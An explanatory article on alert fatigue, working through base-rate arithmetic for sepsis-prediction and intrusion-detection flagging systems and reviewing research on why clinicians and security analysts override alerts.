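# Alert fatigue and the overriding of alerts from AI flagging systems

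## What a flagging system does and why most of its alerts can be false

An AI flagging system is software that scores cases, such as hospital patients, prescriptions or events on a computer network, and alerts a person to those that score at or above a set threshold. Some systems apply fixed rules and others use a model trained on past cases. In both, the software checks every case and a person looks at the few it flags. Hospitals use these systems to find patients who are getting worse, and security teams use them to find intruders.

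People dismiss many of the alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of pop-up alerts in hospitals. This may be partly because most of the alerts are false, which can happen even with an accurate system if the events it is meant to detect are rare enough.

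### From score to response

A hospital might use version 2 of the Early Detection of Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, to alert doctors to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors in the earlier ones. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). When a patient on a general ward develops sepsis, a nurse might record a fever and a faster heart rate, and the laboratory might send back a blood result. These entries raise the patient's score, and when it reaches the threshold, a message opens on the doctor's screen. The doctor can examine the patient,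 order blood cultures and start antibiotics, or can close the message and return to the interrupted task.

At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, software calls the medical emergency team directly when a patient's early warning score (a weighted total of points for abnormal signs) is high enough. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* found that this shortened the time between a patient's deterioration and the call.

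On a company network the case is an event, such as a login or a connection between two machines. Detection software compares events with the signatures of known attacks, or with a learned picture of normal activity, and sends an alert to a central queue when an event matches a signature or looks unusual enough. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, works through the queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which tier-1 analysts do the triage, sorting alerts into those to investigate and those to close. Tier-2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 hunts for threats and does forensic work. The analyst therefore sees an alert as one line in a long list, rather than as an interruption,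 as a doctor does.

In both settings somebody has chosen the threshold. A lower one catches more real events and also flags more harmless cases.

### The four outcomes and the value of an alert

A case either contains the event or does not, and the system either raises an alert or stays silent, which gives four outcomes. An alert is a true alert if the event is present and a false alert if it is not. Silence is a miss if the event is present and a correct silence if it is not.

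Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the event that it leaves unflagged. Developers can measure both on a test set. Neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event is present.

A doctor or analyst responding to an alert needs to know how likely it is to be true. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of alerts that are true. Dividing 1 by the PPV gives the number needed to evaluate, which is how many alerts someone must check, on average, to find one real event.

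PPV follows from the other three quantities by counting. Out of N cases, N × base rate contain the event, and the system flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The remaining N × (1 − base rate) cases do not contain it, and the system wrongly flags a share of those equal to 1 − specificity. PPV is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

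This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) gives the same formula for hospital use, with a realistic base rate for general wards of about 2 deteriorations per 100 patient-days.

At a 2% base rate, 20 of every 1,000 patient-days contain a real deterioration. A system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 16 of them and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are true, so the PPV is 14% and they must check about seven alerts to find one real deterioration.

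Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alerts when the event is much rarer. If 100 out of one million network events are attacks, a system with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 99 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which is 9,999 false alerts. The PPV is about 1%, and an analyst must check about 102 alerts for each attack the system detects.

Most alerts are false whenever the share of harmless cases that the system flags is larger than roughly the base rate times the sensitivity. That limit is about 1.6% in the hospital example, where the system flags 10% of harmless cases, and about 0.01% in the security example, where it flags 1%. Better sensitivity helps little. If the hospital system caught all 20 deteriorations, its PPV would rise only from 14% to 17%, whereas raising specificity from 90% to 99% at the original sensitivity would raise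 it to 62%.

When the system raises no alert, it is usually right, largely because deterioration is rare. In the hospital example, 882 of the 886 patient-days without an alert (99.5%) were correctly left unflagged, but a system that never raised an alert would still be correct on 98% of all patient-days. The 4 misses are a fifth of all the patients who deteriorated.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

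Axelsson (2000) applied the base-rate fallacy to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is the habit of judging what a test result means without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that has the same numbers as the security example above. The test is 99% accurate for both ill and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 is ill. Someone who tests positive then has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson says surprised him too.

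Axelsson imagines a small site with a few dozen users whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each touches about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are intrusive. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. At the same false alarm rate but a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, 58% of alarms would be true. If the site instead accepted 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of alarms would be true. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. In published tests, several detectors produced false alarms at 10 to 1,000 times his maximum rate, though the best signature-based ones came close to it.

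Axelsson's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but he calls the base rates he used subjective. He also predicted that security officers would learn to ignore all alarms if the PPV was low, even at sites with few enough alarms to investigate every one. The formula does not prove this. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support it, so he relied on research on operators of power stations, mills and ships.

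Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, used the argument to estimate how many analysts an organisation would need. He assumed an inbound flow of 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million data packets an hour, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, which he considers a good result for current research. This detector would produce about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. No security operations centre works this way, and Erbacher grants that the problem is milder when software judges whole sessions instead of single packets. His estimate is best read as a reason to distrust a false alert percentage reported without the volume of traffic.

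The calculated share of false alerts also depends on what counts as one case. Sepsis models rescore a patient repeatedly during a stay, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many evaluations work at the patient level, for example by using only the highest prediction. A patient who stays five uneventful days gives the system at least five chances to raise a false alert, yet an evaluation that counts the stay as one case records at most one. Base rate, sensitivity and specificity therefore have to refer to the same unit when they are used in the formula.

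In practice, the share of alerts that are true can be lower than in the worked example. Ndichu and colleagues, citing *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), report that in one large SOC only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Some of the other alerts concern attempted attacks, and others are benign triggers, where the software correctly detects something that is harmless or that the organisation has decided to tolerate. Whether these count as false alerts depends on what the organisation wants to find. The clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed made a similar distinction when they complained of alerts that were technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient.

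### Two rates that reports confuse

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, or 1 − specificity. The share of alerts that are false is 1 − positive predictive value (PPV). Both count false alerts, but the first divides them by all harmless cases and the second by all alerts, so the two figures can differ greatly when the events are rare.

| | Hospital example | Security example |
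|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True alerts | 16 | 99 |
| Misses | 4 | 1 |
| False alerts | 98 | 9,999 |
| Correct silences | 882 | 989,901 |
| False positive rate | 98 / 980 = 10% | 9,999 / 999,900 = 1% |
| Share of alerts that are false | 98 / 114 = 86% | 9,999 / 10,098 = 99% |

A vendor who advertises a "1% false alarm rate" and an analyst who complains that 99% of alarms are false may be describing the same product, mainly because people use "false alarm rate" for different measures. Erbacher found intrusion-detection papers that used it for the false positive rate, for the share of alerts that are false, and even for the share of attacks that the system misses. One paper compared rates from several others in a single table although they had been calculated with different formulas. Axelsson defines the term as the false positive rate but then writes of a 50% false alarm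 rate among 100 alarms, which can only mean the share of alarms that are false. In medicine, *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 earlier reviews, lists under one heading both false positive rates and the share of alerts that are false.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common summary of accuracy, has a related weakness because it doesn't take the base rate into account. It is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a random case with the event than to a random case without it. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sample scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93, but at 85% sensitivity only 11% of its alerts are true. The other has a lower AUROC of 0.88, but at 70% sensitivity 30% of its alerts are true. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction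 Model* (2026) found a similar pattern in Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 but a low PPV and a high alert burden (the number of alerts people receive and the work they cause).

A low PPV is not in itself a fault. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that a PPV under 50% would usually be unacceptable in a diagnostic test, because it would mislabel people as ill. For an early warning score, a PPV of 50% means two brief assessments for each deterioration found, which is little work if the alternative is a death. In the hospital example, a flagged patient is seven times as likely to be deteriorating as an average one, so the flag is useful. Whether it justifies seven checks depends on how long a check takes and what else the staff have to do.

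### Kinds of alert, and what it means to override one

A person overrides an alert by dismissing it or by carrying on without taking the recommended action. The way they do this depends on how the alert reaches them.

An interruptive alert is a pop-up that requires the user to act or acknowledge it before going on. The user overrides it by closing it without taking the recommended step, often after choosing a reason from a list. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), a study of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. The study counted "remind me next visit" separately, as a deferral. In 650 of the overrides, doctors said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may not have followed through, but a doctor who overrides an alert has not necessarily ignored it.

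A passive flag appears on the screen and leaves the user free to continue. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, presented the same advice about a heart-failure drug both as a pop-up when the doctor placed an order and as a passive item in the sidebar. Nobody has to click a passive flag away, so overriding it means not doing what it recommends. Ray and colleagues count this as an override, but the record then looks the same whether the doctor considered the advice and rejected it or never saw it.

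*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents the user from proceeding or lets them proceed only if a third party overrides it. Under this definition, an override is permission from someone else, perhaps a pharmacist, and a user who gives up on the order has complied with the alert. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term more broadly, for any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on, which would include many ordinary pop-ups. Override rates for hard stops are therefore comparable only between studies that define the term the same way.

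Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) are normally expected to investigate an alert. An analyst overrides it by closing it unexamined or leaving it in the queue until it no longer matters. Closing an alert as harmless after investigating it is not an override.

Alert fatigue ordinarily means a drop in appropriate responses to alerts, which people attribute to too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers dispute the cause and seldom measure the drop itself. A high override rate is poor evidence of alert fatigue, because even a well-rested doctor with perfect judgement would override 98 of the 114 alerts (86%) in the hospital example.

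## Three explanations of why people ignore alerts

Researchers have three main explanations for why people dismiss alerts. One is that repeated false alerts wear down attention and trust until people stop responding even to true ones. Another is that people reasonably dismiss alerts because most aren't worth the time to check. The last is that people receive more alerts than they can handle, or alerts they can't act on.

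All three explanations may apply in the same hospital, but they call for different remedies. A lecture on the dangers of sepsis won't help doctors who ignore the sepsis alert because they have no time. Hiring more doctors could give them that time, but it won't restore their trust in the alert if they have lost it.

### Desensitisation

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Breznitz examines how false alarms damage the credibility of warnings. The title comes from the fable of a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody comes when a real one attacks the flock.

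When alerts repeatedly lead to nothing, people may respond less to later ones for two reasons. They may become desensitised, so that they stop noticing the sound or pop-up or close it by reflex. They may also come to distrust the alerts, so that they notice them but no longer believe them. Ray and colleagues list the two as separate mechanisms in the literature they cite, which includes a 2012 review of hospital monitor alarms by Cvach.

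This can happen even to careful people. In the hospital example, with 98 false alerts for every 16 true ones, a nurse who hurries to the bedside finds nothing wrong about six times out of seven. She learns to expect false alarms, as anyone would, and because true alerts look and sound the same, she expects those to be false too.

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) describe the cry-wolf effect as failing to respond to true alerts and responding late to all alerts. A controller could therefore answer every alert and still be desensitised. Wickens and colleagues note that investigators have partly blamed the effect for some aircraft collisions.

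The obvious remedy is to cut false alerts. Another is to explain them, and Breznitz has a chapter on attempts to restore credibility by telling people what caused a false alarm. The kind of false alert may also matter. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee used a driving simulator to compare random collision warnings that drivers could not make sense of with warnings about situations that the software judged hazardous and the driver did not. The two kinds had different effects on trust and compliance, although both would be counted as false alerts.

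To test for desensitisation, researchers could have one group work for some weeks with a much less accurate system, then give that group and a second group the same alerts, with the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same amount of other work. If desensitisation is real, the first group should miss more of the true alerts or answer them later, and should need time to recover. If the groups behave alike once both know how accurate the present system is, the explanation is wrong.

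Outside the laboratory, researchers can run a weaker version of this test by comparing places with different histories of false alerts. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did this for tornado warnings in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. This is evidence against desensitisation among the public, but it is less informative about nurses and analysts, who may receive more alerts in a shift than a household receives tornado warnings in years.

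### Compliance and reliance

People respond both to a flagging system's alerts and to its silence, and they can lose trust in either. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called these responses compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance means holding back from acting or checking when it is silent. A doctor complies with a sepsis model by examining a patient it has flagged, and relies on it by skipping an extra check on a patient it hasn't flagged.

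People need to know the PPV, or how often alerts are true, to decide whether to comply with an alert, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged cases that are free of the event, to decide whether to rely on silence. False alerts should therefore mainly reduce compliance, because they lower the PPV, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they lower the NPV.

If the number of false alerts in the hospital example doubles from 98 to 196, the PPV falls from 14% to 7.5%, while the NPV stays at about 99.5%. A doctor would then have less reason to respond to an alert, but could rely on the absence of one almost as much as before. If false alerts stay at 98 but the system catches only 8 of the 20 deteriorations, the NPV falls to 98.7%. One in 75 patient-days without an alert would then include a deterioration, up from about one in 220.

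The separation isn't perfect even in theory, because misses also lower the PPV. A system that catches only 8 deteriorations and still raises 98 false alerts has a PPV of 7.5%, the same as if its false alerts had doubled instead. In practice, the two responses change separately only if an unflagged deterioration makes people trust the absence of alerts less and an unnecessary bedside visit makes them trust the alerts less. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite some experiments that support the separation and others in which false alarms affected both responses.

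The distinction matters for safety because doctors who have stopped believing alerts may still take silence as reassurance and make fewer checks of their own. They then ignore flagged patients because the alerts are usually false, and give unflagged patients less attention than they would have without the system. An override log records only the ignored alerts, since nobody has to click on anything when the system is silent.

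### Reasonable judgement

*Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, by Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, calls family doctors' disregard of pertinent reminders a "chronic negligence". Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, took nearly the opposite view of computer users who ignore security warnings. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* argues that they are right to ignore most of the advice security experts give them, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do.

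Applied to a single alert, the argument gives a simple rule. Let B be the benefit of catching one event and C the cost of one check. On average a check brings in PPV × B, because only a true alert yields the benefit. Checking pays only if

PPV × B > C

or, dividing both sides by B, if the PPV is greater than C / B.

To compare the time spent checking alerts with the benefit of catching events, we need to measure both in the same unit. Suppose that a check takes six minutes and that catching one event is worth 600 minutes of staff time. (That is far too little for a patient's life, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.) The break-even PPV is then 6 / 600, or 1%. In the hospital example, where the PPV is 14%, each six-minute check brings an average benefit worth 84 minutes, so the doctor should check every alert. In the security example, where the PPV is just under 1%, the average benefit is worth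 about 5.9 minutes, slightly less than the six minutes a check takes, so the analyst would do better to ignore every alert.

B is the benefit that the check itself adds, which can be much smaller than the harm at stake. Suppose the ward's nurses have already noticed 19 of every 20 deteriorations by the time the alert appears. The check then changes a patient's care in only one in 20 true alerts, so the average benefit of a true alert falls from 600 minutes to 30. With the PPV still at 14%, a check takes six minutes and gives an average benefit worth about four, so the doctor now has good reason to ignore the alerts even though they are as accurate as before.

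C also varies because it includes whatever the person leaves undone to make the check. Six minutes away from other work matter far more during a resuscitation than on a quiet night.

Herley made the same calculation for whole populations. If a precaution lowers the yearly chance of an attack by Δp, and an attack does harm H, the precaution is worthwhile only if its yearly burden is less than Δp × H. In his example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that uses up more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

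He thought that experts miss this because they give no value to users' time and because they describe the worst-case harm, while users care about the average. If a fraction p of users suffer an attack each year, the worst-case harm is 1/p times the average. For the 1% attack, it is 100 times the average.

Herley's most extreme case was the certificate warning, which a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. As far as he could determine, every certificate warning that users saw was false, and he knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. If the PPV is zero, checking a warning is never worth the effort. He also reported that phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, because attackers would rather do without one than risk setting off the warning. The warning may therefore deter some attacks, a benefit the PPV does not measure. Herley accepted that browsers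 still needed certificates.

People who hold this view would make alerts more accurate or quicker to check, rather than train people to take them more seriously. They would switch off any alert that still wasn't worth checking.

The argument's weakness is that it can explain any behaviour. Herley at one point judged whether advice was worth following by whether users followed it, and if ignoring an alert proves that it wasn't worth checking, no evidence could count against him. The claim becomes testable only when someone other than the user estimates PPV, B and C. If the argument is right, people will then ignore alerts below the break-even point, respond to those above it, and check more often when checking becomes quicker. If they regularly dismiss alerts that were clearly worth checking, they are not following the rule.

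Herley's users were mostly deciding about their own time, and their banks usually refunded stolen money. But when a doctor skips a check, she saves her own time and the patient bears the risk. Ignoring the alert could therefore be reasonable for the doctor and wrong for the hospital, unless she gives the patient's interests their full weight in B.

### Probability matching

The decision rule has a consequence that many people don't follow. If the alerts all look alike, the best policy is to answer all of them or none. Suppose a person answers a share q of the alerts. The average gain per alert is then

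q × (PPV × B − C)

If the part in brackets is positive, a larger q is always better, so the person should answer every alert; if it's negative, they should answer none. A value of q in between can never do better than the better of these two policies.

In probability matching, a person acts on alerts about as often as the alerts are true. Someone who learns that 30% of alerts are true acts on roughly 30% of them. Suppose this person has no way to check an alert, and that acting on a false one is as bad as ignoring a true one. Ignoring every alert would be the right decision 70 times out of 100. With matching, the person acts on 30 alerts, of which about 9 are true, and ignores 70, of which about 49 are false. That makes about 58 correct decisions, 12 fewer than ignoring every alert.

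Matching can be much more harmful when the event is serious. In the hospital example, the rule requires checking all 114 alerts. A doctor who matched would check about 16 of them, and if she couldn't tell which were true, she would find only about 2 of the 16 real deteriorations.

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, reported the same percentages in almost the same words, so the two are probably best counted as one result.

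A group average can look like matching even when nobody in the group is matching. If three people out of ten answer every alert and the other seven answer none, the group answers 30% of alerts. Manzey and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at individuals, many of whom were at one extreme or the other. They suggest that people who mixed their responses were reluctant to simply ignore an alarm, so they compromised by answering some.

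Matching fits none of the three explanations neatly. People who match pay attention to how often alerts are true, as reasonable judgement requires, but they don't turn that knowledge into the best policy. They also keep responding, although desensitisation would suggest that they stop. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding even to warnings that had no validity.

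Matching is easier to defend when alerts differ from one another, as real ones usually do. A doctor usually knows something about the patient that the software doesn't, and can use it to pick out the alerts most likely to be true. If she picked perfectly, she would act on exactly the 14% that were true. Someone who matched blindly would act on the same share of alerts but would probably miss most of the true ones.

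### Overload and the design of the work

Suppose an analyst receives 12 alerts an hour and each takes six minutes to investigate. That is 72 minutes of work every hour. Even with no breaks or other duties, the analyst can investigate only ten alerts an hour, so 16 of the 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift go unanswered. This would happen even if the analyst trusted every alert and believed each one deserved a check.

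If the analyst takes alerts in the order they arrive, a sixth of the true ones also go unchecked. Even if the detector flags 99% of attacks, the analyst would then investigate only about 83% of them. The analyst could check every alert by spending five minutes on each, but these shorter checks might miss attacks that longer ones would have found.

People can be overloaded even when the average number of alerts is manageable, because alerts don't arrive evenly. At an average of eight alerts an hour, the same analyst has 48 minutes of work per hour. But if the alerts arrive independently of one another, about 18% of hours will bring more than the ten that the analyst can finish. An analyst with a queue can catch up later, but a doctor who has to answer each pop-up before going on with an order can't put it off in the same way.

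People may also be unable to take in several alerts at once. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes a 1972 study by Duncan in which seven alarms came up simultaneously. The skilled operator never seemed to use more than four of them, and often used only one. This is a secondhand account of one old study, so the exact numbers matter less than the existence of a limit.

The other half of this explanation concerns who receives the alert, when, and what they can do about it. If a hospital sends a sepsis alert to a nurse who can't order antibiotics, the nurse can only pass it on. A drug alert is of little use to a doctor who is covering the ward for an hour and doesn't want to change a colleague's prescription. These people may dismiss an accurate and important alert because they are the wrong people to receive it.

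Gani and colleagues collected family doctors' accounts from nine qualitative studies. The doctors complained that there were too many reminders and that they had to respond to them in the middle of other work, and they wanted training in how to use them. Slow connections and overloaded practice software also delayed alerts, which frustrated the doctors and increased the risk of errors. They still valued the reminders, particularly when they were busy. Such interviews are good evidence of what annoys doctors, but weaker evidence of why they dismiss a particular alert. The doctors also doubted the accuracy of the reminders, which would fit the other two explanations just as well.

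If overload is the cause, the remedies are more staff, quicker checks or fewer alerts. Removing even true alerts would help if they repeat what the person already knows. Changing who receives alerts, or when, may help without removing any. A 2019 review by Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, which Ray and colleagues include, concluded that better interaction design and tailoring to clinical roles might reduce fatigue from medication alerts.

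An overloaded person should answer fewer alerts when other work increases, even if the PPV stays the same, and answer more again as soon as the work eases. A desensitised person should recover only slowly, after enough true alerts to rebuild trust. If people ignore the same share of alerts on quiet shifts as on busy ones, and have the authority to act on them, overload and poor work design cannot be the main cause.

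The overload explanation overlaps with reasonable judgement, because a busy person's time is worth more and C rises with the workload. When Manzey and colleagues gave people an extra task, some went back to ignoring alarms that they could have checked. Herley connected the two ideas through what he called an effort budget. Once users have used up the effort they have for security, they cannot follow new advice, however sensible, without dropping earlier advice. The two explanations still differ about alerts that are worth checking, because a person with enough time should answer all of them, while an overloaded person will have to leave some.

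### Why override rates cannot decide between them

All three explanations lead people to override a large share of alerts when there are many alerts and few of them are true. In the hospital example, a doctor with perfect judgement would override 86% of the alerts, and two others could reach the same rate for entirely different reasons:

| | False alerts overridden (of 98) | True alerts overridden (of 16) | Override rate |
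|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every false alert | 98 | 0 | 86% |
| Closes six alerts in seven out of habit | about 84 | about 14 | 86% |
| Runs out of time after the first 16 alerts | about 84 | about 14 | 86% |

The doctor who recognises false alerts misses no deteriorating patients, and the other two miss about 14 each. Experts reviewing the overrides could distinguish the first doctor from the others, because they would judge all of that doctor's overrides appropriate. They couldn't distinguish the doctor acting out of habit from the one who ran out of time without knowing how much work each had, or seeing what happened when their workload changed.

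Researchers have seldom collected even the first kind of evidence. Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning stated criteria for deciding whether it is present. They found one, in a 2017 review by Kane-Gill and colleagues, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. But the number of alerts is a supposed cause of fatigue, and researchers who measure only that number cannot tell whether more alerts lead to more fatigue.

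The reviews relied mostly on figures that are easy to get from a computer log. Twelve of the 22 reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate and ten the acceptance rate. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Ray and colleagues did not check how much the reviews overlapped in the original studies they used, so some of these figures may count the same studies more than once.

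Ray and colleagues argue that comparing override rates across types of alert would be more informative. If doctors were so fatigued that they had stopped distinguishing between alerts, they should override every type at a similar rate. Inappropriate overrides would then be most common for the type of alert that was most often relevant.

Ray and colleagues apply this to a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, in which override rates differed considerably between types of warning. Warnings about interactions between two drugs had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Ray and colleagues think doctors may have underestimated these warnings in particular, either because they misjudged them or because the warnings were poorly designed. If so, showing the severity of the interaction more clearly might help more than reducing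 the number of warnings, and a stricter filter could remove some that mattered.

The comparison is useful but not conclusive. Doctors could become desensitised to one type of alert and not to others, especially if that type looks distinctive and has often been wrong. In that case, different override rates would be a sign of fatigue. Similar rates might only mean that the types were about equally likely to be correct, or that the doctors had no time to read any of the alerts.

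Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after controlling for other influences. Investigators would first have to judge whether each response was right for the patient, ideally by explicit criteria, and then track the rate over time. The fall has to last because a busy winter or a staff shortage could lower the rate temporarily without any fatigue.

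This clearly improves on counting overrides, although Ray and colleagues describe the proposal as hypothetical and say it still needs testing. It would also be hard to use in a hospital that has had alerts for ten years, because any fatigue may have set in long before someone measures the baseline.

Even a well-measured fall in appropriate responses would not establish its cause. Doctors might have lost trust in the alerts, or might gradually have received more than they had time to handle. The PPV might also have dropped so far that checking was no longer worthwhile, in which case sensible doctors would stop checking and miss the few true alerts that remained. Kane-Gill and colleagues suggested measuring cognitive load or desensitisation separately, alongside inappropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues also want to test whether overload, distrust and desensitisation accompany the fall.

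## Do false alerts make people slower to answer true ones?

False alerts can slow people's responses to true ones, but the evidence is weaker than many papers on alert fatigue imply. In laboratory experiments where researchers control how many alerts are false, false alerts slow people's work, and people accept or ignore alerts according to how often they are right. Researchers have found it harder to show that false alerts make people miss more true ones when they can check the alerts. Field studies mostly find that people exposed to more alerts respond less, but these studies are correlational. When one group of researchers repeated its study of nurses and adjusted for other influences, recent exposure to alerts no longer made a difference.

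### Experiments with unreliable alerts

The students Bliss and colleagues tested mostly answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. False alarms clearly reduced their compliance, though not necessarily by desensitising them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) describes several experiments in which researchers told people that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and people complied at about those rates. Someone who ignores alarms after being told how often they are wrong is making a judgement, and may not have heard enough alarms to become desensitised.

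People also respond more slowly to unreliable alarms when they can check them. Layman and Roden, citing two experiments from 1995, attribute the delay to the time that checking takes. A slow response can therefore be a sign of more care.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Each of 32 paid undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge's reading left the safe range. Such failures occurred in 40 of the 80 30-second trials. One group had no help. The other three groups had a spoken alert, which was always right for one group, gave 32 false alarms for another, and missed 32 of the 40 failures for the last. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen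 showed whether they had answered correctly.

Students who received false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alert, because they agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They still agreed with 93% of true alerts, compared with 96% among students whose alert was always right. Students whose alert missed most failures watched the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

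False alarms also changed what students did when the alert was silent. This version of the alert never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded. But they steered worse during silent periods than students with the perfect alert, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. This contradicts the simple prediction that false alarms reduce compliance but don't affect reliance. It also makes one worry about hospitals less certain, because staff who lose faith in alerts might check unflagged patients more often, at the expense of their other work.

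The experiment is good evidence that the alert's errors caused these differences, but each condition had only about eight students, who did 40 minutes of trials. Even in the false-alarm condition, 40 of the 72 alerts were true, a PPV of 56%, compared with 14% in the hospital example.

In a 2007 synthesis of earlier studies, Wickens and Dixon also estimated that an unreliable aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. Both unreliable alerts in the gauge experiment were below this limit, as they were right in only 60% of trials. But reliability here means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly stays silent. The system in the hospital example is right on 898 of 1,000 patient-days, well above the limit, even though 86% of its alerts are false. A hospital therefore can't use the limit to decide how low a PPV its staff will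 tolerate.

### The intrusion-detection experiment

Layman and Roden used a task closer to a security analyst's work. They recruited 52 volunteers, largely through computing courses and mailing lists at a university, and randomly divided them into two groups. The volunteers played junior analysts who decided whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst. Each alert showed that a user had logged in from two distant cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, too quickly to have travelled between them. A playbook listed typical travel times and explained innocent causes, such as a virtual private network that disguises where a user is. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alerts, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false (86% false). The volunteers did not know in advance how reliable the alerts were and received no feedback during the main task.

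The groups escalated similar shares of the true alerts, with medians of 83% in the group where 50% of alerts were false and 86% in the group where 86% were false. Median precision, the share of escalated alerts that were true, was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second. The second group also took about 40% longer. Layman and Roden describe the difference in precision as 47%, but it is 47 percentage points. They conclude that a lower false alarm rate would make analysts considerably more accurate.

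The precision result doesn't support that conclusion, because precision depends on the share of alerts that are true. Suppose a volunteer in the first group escalates 20 of the 25 true alerts and 5 of the 25 false ones, for a precision of 80%. With the same skill, the volunteer would escalate on average 5.6 of the 7 true alerts and 8.6 of the 43 false ones in the other group. Precision would fall to 39% without any change in behaviour, which accounts for most of the observed drop. The two groups classified almost the same share of all alerts correctly, 75% and 76% on average.

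Volunteers took 21.4 seconds per alert in the group with more false alerts and 15.6 seconds in the other, whereas desensitised people would be expected to dismiss alerts more quickly. One volunteer reported escalating many more alerts than seemed necessary to avoid missing a threat. That fits reasonable judgement better than desensitisation, at least if the volunteer thought a miss was much worse than a wasted investigation. False alerts may also have taken longer to judge, but Layman and Roden did not compare decision times for true and false alerts.

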